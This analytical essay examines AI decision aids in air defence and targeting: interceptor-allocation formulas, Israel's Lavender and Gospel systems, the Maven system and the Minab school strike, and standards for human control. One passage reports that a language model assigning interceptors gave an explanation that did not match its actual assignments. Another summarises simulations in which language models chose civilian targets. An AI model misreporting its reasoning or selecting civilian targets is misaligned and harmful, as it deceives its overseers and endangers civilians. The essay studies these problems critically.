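Here j stands for a threat and i for a type of weapon. Vⱼ is the value of what threat j endangers, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one shot from weapon i stops it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of shots from weapon i assigned to it. The product over the weapons is the chance that the threat gets past all of them. Multiplying that chance by Vⱼ gives the expected loss from one threat, and adding up these losses gives the expected loss from the whole raid. The software searches for the assignment that minimises this total with the interceptors in stock.

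Suppose one missile is heading for an airbase with a value of 10 and another for a town with a value of 6. The defenders have three interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success.

| Interceptors for airbase / town | Chance airbase is hit | Chance town is hit | Expected loss (airbase 10, town 6) | Expected loss (airbase 6, town 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 2.7% | 100% | 6.27 | 10.16 |
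| 2 / 1 | 9% | 30% | 2.70 | 3.54 |
| 1 / 2 | 30% | 9% | 3.54 | 2.70 |
| 0 / 3 | 100% | 2.7% | 10.16 | 6.27 |

The best plan sends two interceptors to protect the airbase and one to protect the town. If the values assigned to the airbase and the town were swapped, the town would get two interceptors, and its chance of being hit would fall from 30 percent to 9 percent. The officer's screen may show only "two interceptors to track 1, one to track 2", which looks like a purely technical result.

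In this example, the order of the values matters more than their exact size. With the town valued at 6, the airbase gets two interceptors if its own value is anywhere from just over 6 to about 67, and all three if it is higher.

The hit probabilities can also reverse the advice. If each interceptor had a 90 percent chance of stopping the missile aimed at the airbase, a second interceptor there would add little, and the formula would assign it to the town. Manufacturers normally supply these probabilities, according to Lötter and colleagues. The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently, which is wrong if the same decoy can fool both.

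### Leaving a place undefended

The formula values each missile separately, which can mislead when several missiles are heading for the same place and one may be enough to destroy it. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, instead value the places and maximise the expected value of what survives. The best plan is then often a "preferential defence", which protects some places well and leaves others with no interceptors.

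In one of their examples, ten missiles are aimed at a single place. Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, and each missile that gets through has a 90 percent chance of destroying the place. The place survives about 14 percent of the time with one interceptor per missile, and 69 percent with two.

Suppose that two equally valuable towns each face such an attack and the defenders have twenty interceptors. Splitting the interceptors evenly gives each town a 14 percent chance of survival. Choosing one town by coin toss and defending only that one gives each town about a 35 percent chance before the toss. The coin toss is better for the residents of both towns, but few commanders would want to explain it to the residents of the undefended town. The formula ranks the towns equally, so unless someone has specified how to break ties, the order in which the towns appear in a database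 may determine which one is defended.

Preferential defence works only if the defenders know where each missile will land. Otherwise, as Hosein and Athans point out, the best they can do is try to destroy the most dangerous missiles.

### Who sets the values

In American doctrine, commanders draw up two lists of what to protect in advance. The critical asset list covers what matters most to the campaign, and the shorter defended asset list covers what the available forces can protect. Someone then has to assign numerical values to the ranked assets, a step that receives little attention in the technical literature. Hosein and Athans put military installations, population centres and harbours on one list and take their values as given.

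*Glaring Holes In UK Air Defense Take Center Stage* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Britain's opposition Conservatives proposed a new network to defend critical infrastructure and military bases. Even with such a network, Britain would have to decide whether to protect a power station or an airfield first when interceptors ran short.

Different levels of command may also have different priorities. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) imagine forces defending an airfield and a nearby city. A strategic AI aid recommends engaging enemy bombers, while the local aid gives priority to cruise missiles already on their way. The project treats the disagreement mainly as a failure of communication, and it lists the lack of a procedure for resolving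 disagreements among the hazards. But the aids could disagree even if both were working perfectly, because one may give more weight to the raids the bombers could fly later and the other to the people the missiles are about to hit. Better data links would not resolve that disagreement, so a person needs clear authority to choose.

### Can a town and an airbase share a scale?

One objection is that the things a commander might protect have no common measure of value. A commander may be unable to say whether a town or an airbase matters more. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding one aircraft to the base would make the base matter more. Yet the commander would probably still be undecided. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it suggests that some hard choices are not ties between equal values. The legal rule of proportionality does not provide a common measure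 either.

The usual reply is that the interceptors have to go somewhere, and anyone can work out what values would justify a given assignment. In the example above, sending all three to the airbase makes sense only if the base matters at least eleven times as much as the town. This is a good reply to a commander who refuses to discuss priorities, but it does not show that a single fixed number captures the reasons for the choice. An airbase matters mainly for what its aircraft can do, which may include protecting the town. If the aircraft leave in the afternoon, the base's morning value of 10 is wrong by evening, while the residents' lives matter as much as they did before.

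Norkin offers two alternatives to relying on values alone. The first is to limit the chance that any given missile gets through. A limit of 10 percent for the town would require giving it two interceptors and would raise the expected loss from 2.70 to 3.54. The same limit for both places would require four interceptors, one more than the defenders have. The second alternative, for when relative values are hard to estimate, is to ignore them and maximise the chance of stopping every missile. In the example, that chance is about 64 percent whichever place gets the second interceptor, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them. A guaranteed minimum of protection for civilians seems more useful, because residents and politicians can understand and debate it.

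### What published decision aids measure

Lötter and colleagues took their measures from a survey in which South African military experts chose weapons for a scenario and explained their choices. The answers yielded fourteen factors, including weather, terrain, range and the cost of ammunition. None concerns civilians or falling wreckage. The survey asked which weapon to use, so the experts may have assumed that others had already taken civilians into account. Even so, civilians would affect the output of software built on these answers only if they were factored into the threat scores.

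The model usefully keeps the cost of ammunition separate from the survival of the threats and shows the officer the best available trade-offs between them. At one stage there are fifteen, ranging from firing nothing to using six weapons at a cost of about four million rand. The officer can see how much extra protection costs at each step, which a single recommendation would not show.

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) used speed as their main measure in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, another project at the Naval Postgraduate School. They divided an engagement into 17 steps and set the level of automation for each according to its risk. They rated prioritising targets as moderate risk and selecting an attack option as high risk, so a person makes the selection. They rated nominating the options as low risk and automated it fully, reasoning that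 a nomination is not an attack. This underestimates the risk, because an officer in a hurry will choose from the list on the screen.

In a scenario that allowed just under ten minutes, these levels of automation were too slow, and the project concluded that defenders would probably have to tolerate more risk. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because Jones and colleagues assumed how long human decisions would take instead of timing them. They assumed that a person would use all of a scenario of about 59 minutes and divided that time equally among the 17 steps, which gave about 3.4 minutes for each human decision.

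### Empty ground and falling wreckage

The formula gives a missile heading for an empty field a value of zero, so it gets no interceptor. Israel's Iron Dome system holds fire on this principle, which is usually right because the saved interceptor can protect people later. But the value is correct only if the predicted impact point and the map are accurate. Farm workers in the field, or families in a settlement missing from the map, get no protection. Predictions are also much less reliable for a drone that can turn than for a rocket on a fixed path.

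The standard formula treats a successful interception as harmless, although wreckage can kill people. Suppose that destroying the missile aimed at the airbase drops wreckage on a suburb and does harm D, measured on the same scale as the other values. The second interceptor then reduces the expected loss by 0.21 × (10 − D) at the airbase or by 0.21 × 6 at the town. The interceptor should therefore go to the town if D is more than 4, and if D is more than 10, the defenders should not try to intercept the missile aimed at the base at all.

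Even with the right D, adding up the harm doesn't account for who suffers it. The people under the wreckage are often not the people the missile threatened, so firing shifts some of the danger onto them. Many people would want a stronger justification for that than slightly lower total harm. Intercepting earlier, over open country, avoids part of the problem but leaves the crew less time to check that the track is hostile.

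### Saving interceptors for the next attack

Interceptors became very scarce in 2026. CSIS estimates that American forces used about 1,500 of their 2,330 Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran, according to Outlook India's *Why NATO Is Worried About Falling US Patriot Interceptor Stocks*. Producing a new one takes 42 months, according to *War With Iran Has Left Western World Exposed to Ballistic Missiles*, an opinion article in The Maritime Executive. An American defence official called the shortage in Europe "beyond critical" in PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026), an Associated Press story. A NATO spokesman rejected that description, though the alliance agrees that it needs many more interceptors. The American official also warned that a military headquarters or a power plant might have to absorb repeated hits, according to The Times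 of Israel's *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe ‘beyond critical’ due to Iran war*.

Ukraine is already in that position. Hindustan Times' *What happens when the West runs out of interceptor missiles*, a syndicated Economist article, reports that Ukraine said it intercepted about 70 percent of Russian ballistic missiles in March 2026, but that the figure fell to 20 percent in July and Ukraine stopped none on the night of 5 August. Russia was also firing more missiles, so the shortage may not explain all of the decline.

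Defenders typically fire at least two interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping the missile, the second raises the overall chance by only 21 percentage points. It would add 70 points against a later missile that would otherwise face no interceptor. If the two missiles threaten equal harm, keeping the second interceptor is better whenever the chance of needing it later exceeds 30 percent. Ukraine is almost certain to need it. The people threatened by today's missile may reasonably object, but those threatened by next week's have an equal claim, even though nobody yet knows who they are.

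Some models allow for this. One objective in *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016) is to keep as many rounds as possible in whichever weapon has the fewest left. Norkin describes another method, which adds the cost of each interceptor to the expected loss. In the airbase example, the second interceptor reduces the expected loss by 2.1, so the software would hold it back if its cost were above 2.1. If the cost is the purchase price of four or five million dollars, the software is trading money against lives. In a shortage, a better figure is the harm the interceptor could prevent later, because money cannot buy a quick replacement.

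The most important decision about allocating interceptors may be made far from any battery. According to Hindustan Times, Lockheed Martin cannot guarantee foreign customers delivery dates for their interceptors because the Pentagon can divert them. A decision in Washington can therefore leave a foreign city undefended before any software runs.

### Should the weights be explicit?

Writing the values down lets people inspect and argue about them. A reviewer can ask why the town's value is 6, and engineers can test what happens if it is 11. The software could also show the officer the value at which its advice would change, which would be more informative than a recommendation alone.

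The objection is that a written value such as 6 looks like a measurement. Officers may defer to it, and it may stay in the database long after the reasons for it have stopped applying. This danger is real, but the airbase example suggests it is manageable, because a wide range of values gave the same advice. An analyst can find the few cases where changing the values would change the advice and refer them to a commander in advance.

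Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Roux and van Vuuren note that developers usually keep the inner workings of these systems secret. There are also good military reasons to hide the priorities. *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, a technical report on allocating interceptors in advance, assumes that the attacker knows how many there are but not which places they protect. An attacker who knew that too would aim at the unprotected places. Governments could still publish the principles, such as a guaranteed minimum of protection for civilians, and let legislators with security clearance examine the numbers.

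Newer software may make the weights harder to inspect. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* calls hand-set weights brittle and instead uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign the interceptors. In its simulation, ten interceptors stopped all ten missiles aimed at three defended places, and conventional methods did about as well. There was an interceptor for every missile, so the model never had to leave a place unprotected.

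The method also still relies on value judgements. The instructions to the model include priorities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three places, but there is no longer a stated rule for weighing those priorities against distance, speed and time. The model can give a reason for its choice, but the reason may not match what it did. In a sample response printed in the paper, the explanation describes two interceptors switching targets to deal sooner with the highest-priority threat, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one.

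## AI-recommended targets in air strikes

Planners of air strikes have to find their targets, whereas air defence crews respond to whatever is flying towards them. AI has greatly sped up the search for targets, so armed forces can now strike far more of them than before, but the people who check the targets read no faster than they used to.

### From raw data to a strike

Suppose an army is looking for members of an armed group in a city, and a shopkeeper there has just bought a second-hand phone from one of them.

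The Israeli army collects phone records, intercepted messages, drone video, satellite images and payment data. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that analysts cannot sort this much data by hand, so software typically cleans it and picks out people or objects of interest. The data can contain errors before any model scores anyone. For example, if a phone changes hands, its records mix the habits of two owners.

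A model scores people by how closely their data resemble those of known members of a militant group. A shopkeeper whose phone has been in chat groups with militants could score above the threshold officers have set, and the software would then nominate him as a target. Software can similarly nominate buildings by comparing them with known military sites.

When software wrongly nominates a shopkeeper as a militant from his phone records, the analyst who checks the nomination has the best chance of catching the mistake. If she relies on the same records, she will probably agree with the software. She needs different evidence, such as a recent photograph or an informant who knows the street. The later steps cannot make up for a poor check, because everyone involved assumes that the shopkeeper is a militant. Planners choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians it will kill, a lawyer and a commander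 weigh those deaths against the military gain, and an operator locates the phone. Even the damage report will look good, because the bomb will have hit the intended house.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three of the Israeli military's targeting tools. Gospel lists structures to attack, including tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures whose destruction is reportedly meant to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. "Where's Daddy?" tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

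Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the model a set of people whom the military already regards as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, since some of them may be militants too. The model identifies features that the known group shares and searches for them in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, a commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, suggests that these features might include sharing a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Families who flee bombing also change phones and addresses, so a clue that is useful in peacetime can be misleading in war. The known militants are also only the ones Israeli intelligence had already found, so the features they share may reflect carelessness with phones as much as membership in a militant group.

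Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said that the AI system Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets in the first weeks of the war, and that officers did not have to examine the intelligence used to mark them. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army then bombed many of these people at home, usually at night, while their families were with them.

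The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. According to the +972 investigation, this figure came from a manual check, about two weeks into the war, of a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. It is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, so it needs no further adjustment for how rare militants are in the population. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 marked people would have been marked wrongly. If the sample contained 300 people, the standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 14 percent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. These are estimates of wrong marks, not deaths, because marking a person did not in itself mean an attack.

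The error rate also depends on the threshold in use when staff took the sample. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say that the score runs from 1 to 100 and that the military lowered the threshold when it had aircraft to spare. If 10 percent of the first 20,000 names were wrong, and a lower threshold added 10,000 names of which 30 percent were wrong, the overall error rate would rise only to 17 percent. But strikes on the added names would be wrong three times as often as the original check suggested. If the account is right, the number of free aircraft partly determined who counted as a militant, which no legal rule could justify.

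Some of the larger figures need more caution, including the 850,000 targets that the arms maker Elbit says its systems detected by the end of 2025. Woodcock and Rehak infer from this figure that the military may have targeted half of Gaza's population and infrastructure, but a detected object is not necessarily nominated for attack, and one vehicle seen on ten days may be counted ten times.

One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a suspect had passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes him as saying that officers eventually checked only that the target was a man, for example by his voice. This check could not catch these mistakes, because the phone's new user was also a man. Another officer defended the practice, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target.

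Staff seem to have been scarcer than time. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, which 200 analysts working 12-hour days could finish in about 15 days. Israel may not have had 200 suitable analysts to spare. But an attack on a junior militant asleep at home could usually wait, unlike the interception of a missile in flight.

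Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, relays an Israeli newspaper's account of demand from the top for more targets. Two days into the war, Prime Minister Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. After 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

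Ben Daniel argues that Israel committed genocide and could not have killed so many people without AI. The claim about AI is hard to test, since air forces flattened cities long before they had it. The essay is more convincing when it argues that each strike in a series can look defensible even if the total harm is enormous, and that better precision can encourage more strikes. If better software halves the error rate but the number of strikes rises tenfold, five times as many strikes hit the wrong target.

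### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejects most of these allegations. In an April 2024 statement, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces may attack, and said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently.

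This denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Both statements could be true if the military treats the score as a lead and only the analyst's decision as an identification. In that case, the dispute is about how carefully analysts checked. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

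The argument resumed in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them from intelligence, describe their work. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, directed the film with Rachel Szor, so it is not fully independent confirmation of his reporting. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) objected that nobody can verify who the anonymous witnesses are. The filmmakers say they verified the witnesses' identities and gave editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, access to their evidence, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026).

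On 1 October the military published a ten-page reply. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military denied letting AI select targets. The reply also disputed the film's claim that officers could kill up to 20 civilians to reach a junior Hamas member and up to 200 to reach a senior commander. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the military objects that its thresholds determine when a more senior commander must decide, and that this commander can refuse. The military says that no threshold of 200 ever existed and that the real ones were "much lower", but it did not publish them.

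The distinction is real, but it resolves less than the military suggests. If a strike expected to kill fewer civilians than the threshold needs no higher approval, the threshold in effect permits that strike unless lower-ranking officers regularly refuse such strikes. The military could support its case by publishing how often they refused. On the other side, Rehak treats the reported limits as the minimum number of deaths per strike, although a limit is normally a maximum.

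### Maven and the war on Iran

The American Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is broader than Lavender. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that preparing lists of proposed targets once took staff hours, but that Maven did much of this work in several minutes before the attack on Iran on 28 February 2026.

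O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the American and Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Averaged over the month, that is about 430 a day, almost exactly the pace in Gaza. At this volume, even rare errors become likely. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, 1,000 targets have a 63 percent chance of including at least one mistake, and 13,000 would include about 13.

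The number of targets also affects proportionality. Planners normally put the most important targets first, so each addition to a long list tends to bring less military advantage and therefore justifies less civilian harm. Officials quoted by the news site Axios said that by July the head of US Central Command (Centcom) had told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Software that rewards planners for the number of targets gives them no reason to stop earlier. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible.

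Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Identifying points of interest can still influence which places become targets, because a place that no software or analyst picks out is unlikely to reach the target list.

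### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while O'Connor gives 156 dead and 120 children. The school stood on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were lawful targets, according to Just Security. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. None of these details relies on anonymous officials.

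In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that an initial investigation into the Minab school strike pointed to the US military and that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, a person familiar with the preliminary finding said that Centcom had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later gave Bloomberg the fullest account. Together, these reports describe several chances to catch the error.

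| Stage | What officials reportedly said | What might have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main target database | A link between the two systems |
| Target development | Staff bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old | A block on the target until somebody re-verified it |
| Maven's list | The site, still labelled a Guard facility, became a recommended first-day target | A comparison of the label with recent images |
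| Final review | No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site, after cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one | A map of the civilian surroundings |

Civilian-harm specialists might also have missed the school. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether their checks would have been enough.

The officials also blamed over-reliance on AI, but the accounts are hard to reconcile. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information, which suggests that they saw no such warnings. CNN's sources say that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings and that people ignored them. Perhaps different people used different software, or the warnings were so common that staff stopped noticing them. Better software could supply missing warnings, but if staff ignored the ones they had, a rule would need to stop the process.

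Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it is not an admission of fault.

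The Pentagon has released almost nothing about the Iran school strike. In July, members of Congress demanded that it release the findings of its investigation, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. CNN reported that month that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said that by September the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. O'Connor found that the results were still unpublished on 26 November, and no later release appears to be public. In September, United Nations investigators published their finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

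On present evidence, people rather than AI created the false label years earlier, and staff working more slowly from paper files could have repeated it. AI probably contributed by making so many strikes possible on the first day and by leading some staff to assume that the software was checking what they were not. Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

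### Testing language models as targeting advisers

Language models bring a different risk because they can propose targets as well as sort information about them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this with three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In 90 crisis simulations across three geographic regions, the models played nations and chose actions from a fixed catalogue over several turns, while a "world model" described the consequences.

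Four measures capture the legal and moral risk. The first two are the rates at which a model chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The other two are the average and highest numbers of civilian casualties that the simulation assigned to the strikes a model chose.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. Their average casualty values were 28.4 and 17.6, respectively. The models also accepted more harm as the crisis went on, with the average rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a single-question test would miss.

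The results show how unmodified models behaved in an invented crisis, with no officer to reject their choices. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The tests did not include Claude, the model reportedly used with Maven, or any model from 2026. The three tested models are now well behind the best available, so their scores should not be used to judge whether current systems would do better or worse. A force that wants to use a newer model can repeat the tests on it, preferably with its own rules of engagement in the instructions and an officer reviewing each proposal.

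### What carries over to air defence

Old data is also a danger in air defence, where software relies on records prepared earlier, such as air corridors, flight plans and maps of inhabited places. If a settlement is missing from the map, a battery may let a rocket fall on it, much as a school's absence from the records led planners to attack it in Minab. Each entry needs a date and a person responsible for renewing it.

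Military staff can mistakenly believe that a system is making checks it does not make. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted their system to distinguish missiles from jets, and some Centcom staff apparently trusted Maven to detect outdated intelligence. In both cases, a supplier or an engineer could have told them in advance what the software did not check.

Another lesson from Gaza is that the number of aircraft available for strikes should not affect the threshold for classifying someone as a militant. Similarly, an air defence commander may reasonably consider how many interceptors are left when deciding whether to fire at a hostile drone, but that number should never affect whether the software classifies the drone as hostile.

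The criticism of 20-second reviews in Gaza applies less easily to air defence. Those short reviews were a choice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in all. Air defenders cannot study each track for an hour, so they have to do more of the checking before the attack begins. The Minab planners, by contrast, had nearly nine years of satellite images in which to notice the school. The military case for a sudden, massive first strike does not explain why nobody re-examined a fixed site beforehand.

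Holding fire is also riskier for air defenders, because an attacker that gets through can kill people. On 1 March 2026, an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

Air defence also relies on different evidence from Lavender. A radar detects the object itself and measures its current speed and course, even if the crew has to infer who is flying it. Lavender inferred people's membership of an armed group from their associations and habits, and identifying a missile doesn't require that kind of guesswork. A 10 percent error rate might therefore be tolerable against small drones where no friendly or civilian aircraft fly, since most errors would waste an interceptor on a bird or a decoy, but it would be intolerable near an airport.

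## What human judgement requires when a person approves the machine's advice

Human approval of AI targeting advice, which officials often cite when defending its use, is reassuring only if the person can judge the advice. Several standards aim to prevent approval without real judgement, but none specifies how much time or information the person needs.

### Three standards for the human role

A US Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's 2023 revision kept this wording but again failed to explain "appropriate", the Arms Control Association notes. The think tank CNAS (2023) describes the wording as a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks. According to Just Security, American diplomats argued in 2016 that the right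 level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. They had a point, since a fixed minimum of 30 seconds for human review would rule out a ship's last-ditch defence against a missile, but without any minimum a force can call almost any arrangement appropriate.

Other parts of the directive are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the screen, including which actions they perform and which the system does. A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from the operator.

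Meaningful human control is a campaigners' standard, which the British group Article 36 popularised in the debate over banning autonomous weapons. It requires a person to have enough understanding, time and power to direct a use of force. Its opposite is "nominal" control, which *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes as an illusion. Under nominal control, a force includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, but that person cannot affect the outcome in an informed way. The paper, by Boardman and McNeish of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also reports a common complaint that meaningful human control is too ambiguous to write into law.

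Britain opposes systems that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", in the policy wording that Boardman and McNeish quoted in 2024. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", because an engineer who selects training data is involved in a system but does not control its shots. But the British standard covers decisions that a standard focused on the moment of firing would miss. The policy also calls for a clear account of how people exercise control and where that control ends. Outsiders could compare this account with what crews do.

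| Standard | What people must have | Where it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | The design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No definition of "appropriate" |
| Meaningful human control | Enough understanding, time and power to direct a use of force | Mainly the use of force itself | No agreed measure of "enough" |
| British | Involvement that is meaningful and suits the context | The system's whole life, from specification to use | People may be involved only long before an attack |

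Suppose a battery fires automatically at ballistic missiles for one night, within limits its commander has set. American officials could call this appropriate because the missiles are so fast. The arrangement could also meet the British standard if people chose and tested the limits carefully. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object unless somebody could still understand and stop each engagement.

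The American standard may change when the Pentagon updates the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That definition would be too weak for air defence, because a crew could arguably meet it by switching off its battery after hitting an airliner. In June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that only recommend targets. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, since a host country might respond by restricting American bases or flights.

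### Conditions that can be tested

A NATO research team tried to make human control easier to assess by dividing it into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish set out. A person needs freedom to choose among the possible actions, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The team treats each as a matter of degree, which is realistic, but a force that relies on an officer's approval as a safeguard needs to know when the officer has too little control for that approval to count. When a person approves a recommendation, the six dimensions reduce to four practical conditions.

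The officer first needs information that does not depend on the recommendation. The NATO list calls for an accurate understanding of the situation, but an officer may get it from the same software that produced the advice. One way to test this is to give the crew a false label in an exercise and check whether anything else available to them contradicts it.

The officer must also have time to use that information. This time runs from when the recommendation appears to the last moment at which firing would still work. Trainers can compare it with the time that competent crews need to find a planted error. If most crews need 20 seconds and the real engagement allows five, even a conscientious officer's approval is not a check on the software.

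To be competent, an officer has to know how to operate the software, when it tends to fail, and what a failure looks like on the screen. Wood and Rebera (2026) explain in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that learned models make this difficult. Some models are opaque in practice because nobody has the time or skill to examine all their parts, while others are opaque in principle because even their developers cannot say what the parts mean. A user who does not know what could cause a mistake cannot easily set limits to avoid it.

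Wood and Rebera's remedy is to develop people's practical judgement, by which they mean the ability of a person of good character and long experience to see what a situation calls for without working through a rule. They argue that software could correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a reason not to attack it. This is plausible for an infantry officer who sees an enemy soldier trying to surrender, but harder to apply to a missile battery. The battery's crew sees symbols rather than people, and because it seldom fires in combat, it gets little of the feedback that makes intuition reliable. Wood and Rebera also regard many of the qualities they value as unquantifiable, but a force can still measure whether its officers catch wrong advice.

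The last condition is real power to refuse. The system has to offer a way to refuse, and the officer must not expect punishment for a reasonable refusal that turns out badly. What happens when the officer does nothing may also decide the outcome, because an overloaded officer will often not respond. A system that needs approval cannot fire without a response, but one that gives the officer only a veto can.

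The share of wrong recommendations that officers refuse is a better measure of their judgement than their overall refusal rate. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong. An officer who refuses only those ten has a refusal rate of 1 percent, and so does one who refuses ten good recommendations and accepts every wrong one. A force can measure how many wrong recommendations its officers catch only if it plants errors or investigates engagements afterwards.

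### A time budget

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to calculate. Suppose a missile flies at 1 kilometre per second and the radar detects it 40 kilometres away, 40 seconds before impact. If identification takes 10 seconds and the interceptor takes 15 to reach the missile, 15 seconds remain for the decision. If five such missiles arrive together, one officer has an average of 3 seconds to decide on each.

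Even this figure overstates the time available, because an interceptor launched at the last moment would meet the missile directly over its target. The decision time is (R − r) / v − i − f, where R is the detection distance, r is the smallest acceptable interception distance, v is the missile's speed, i is the time for identification and f is the interceptor's flight time. In the table, i is always 10 seconds and f is always 15 seconds.

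| Threat and detection distance | Closest acceptable interception | Time to decide | Time per track if five arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 1 km/s, seen at 40 km | At the target | 15 s | 3 s |
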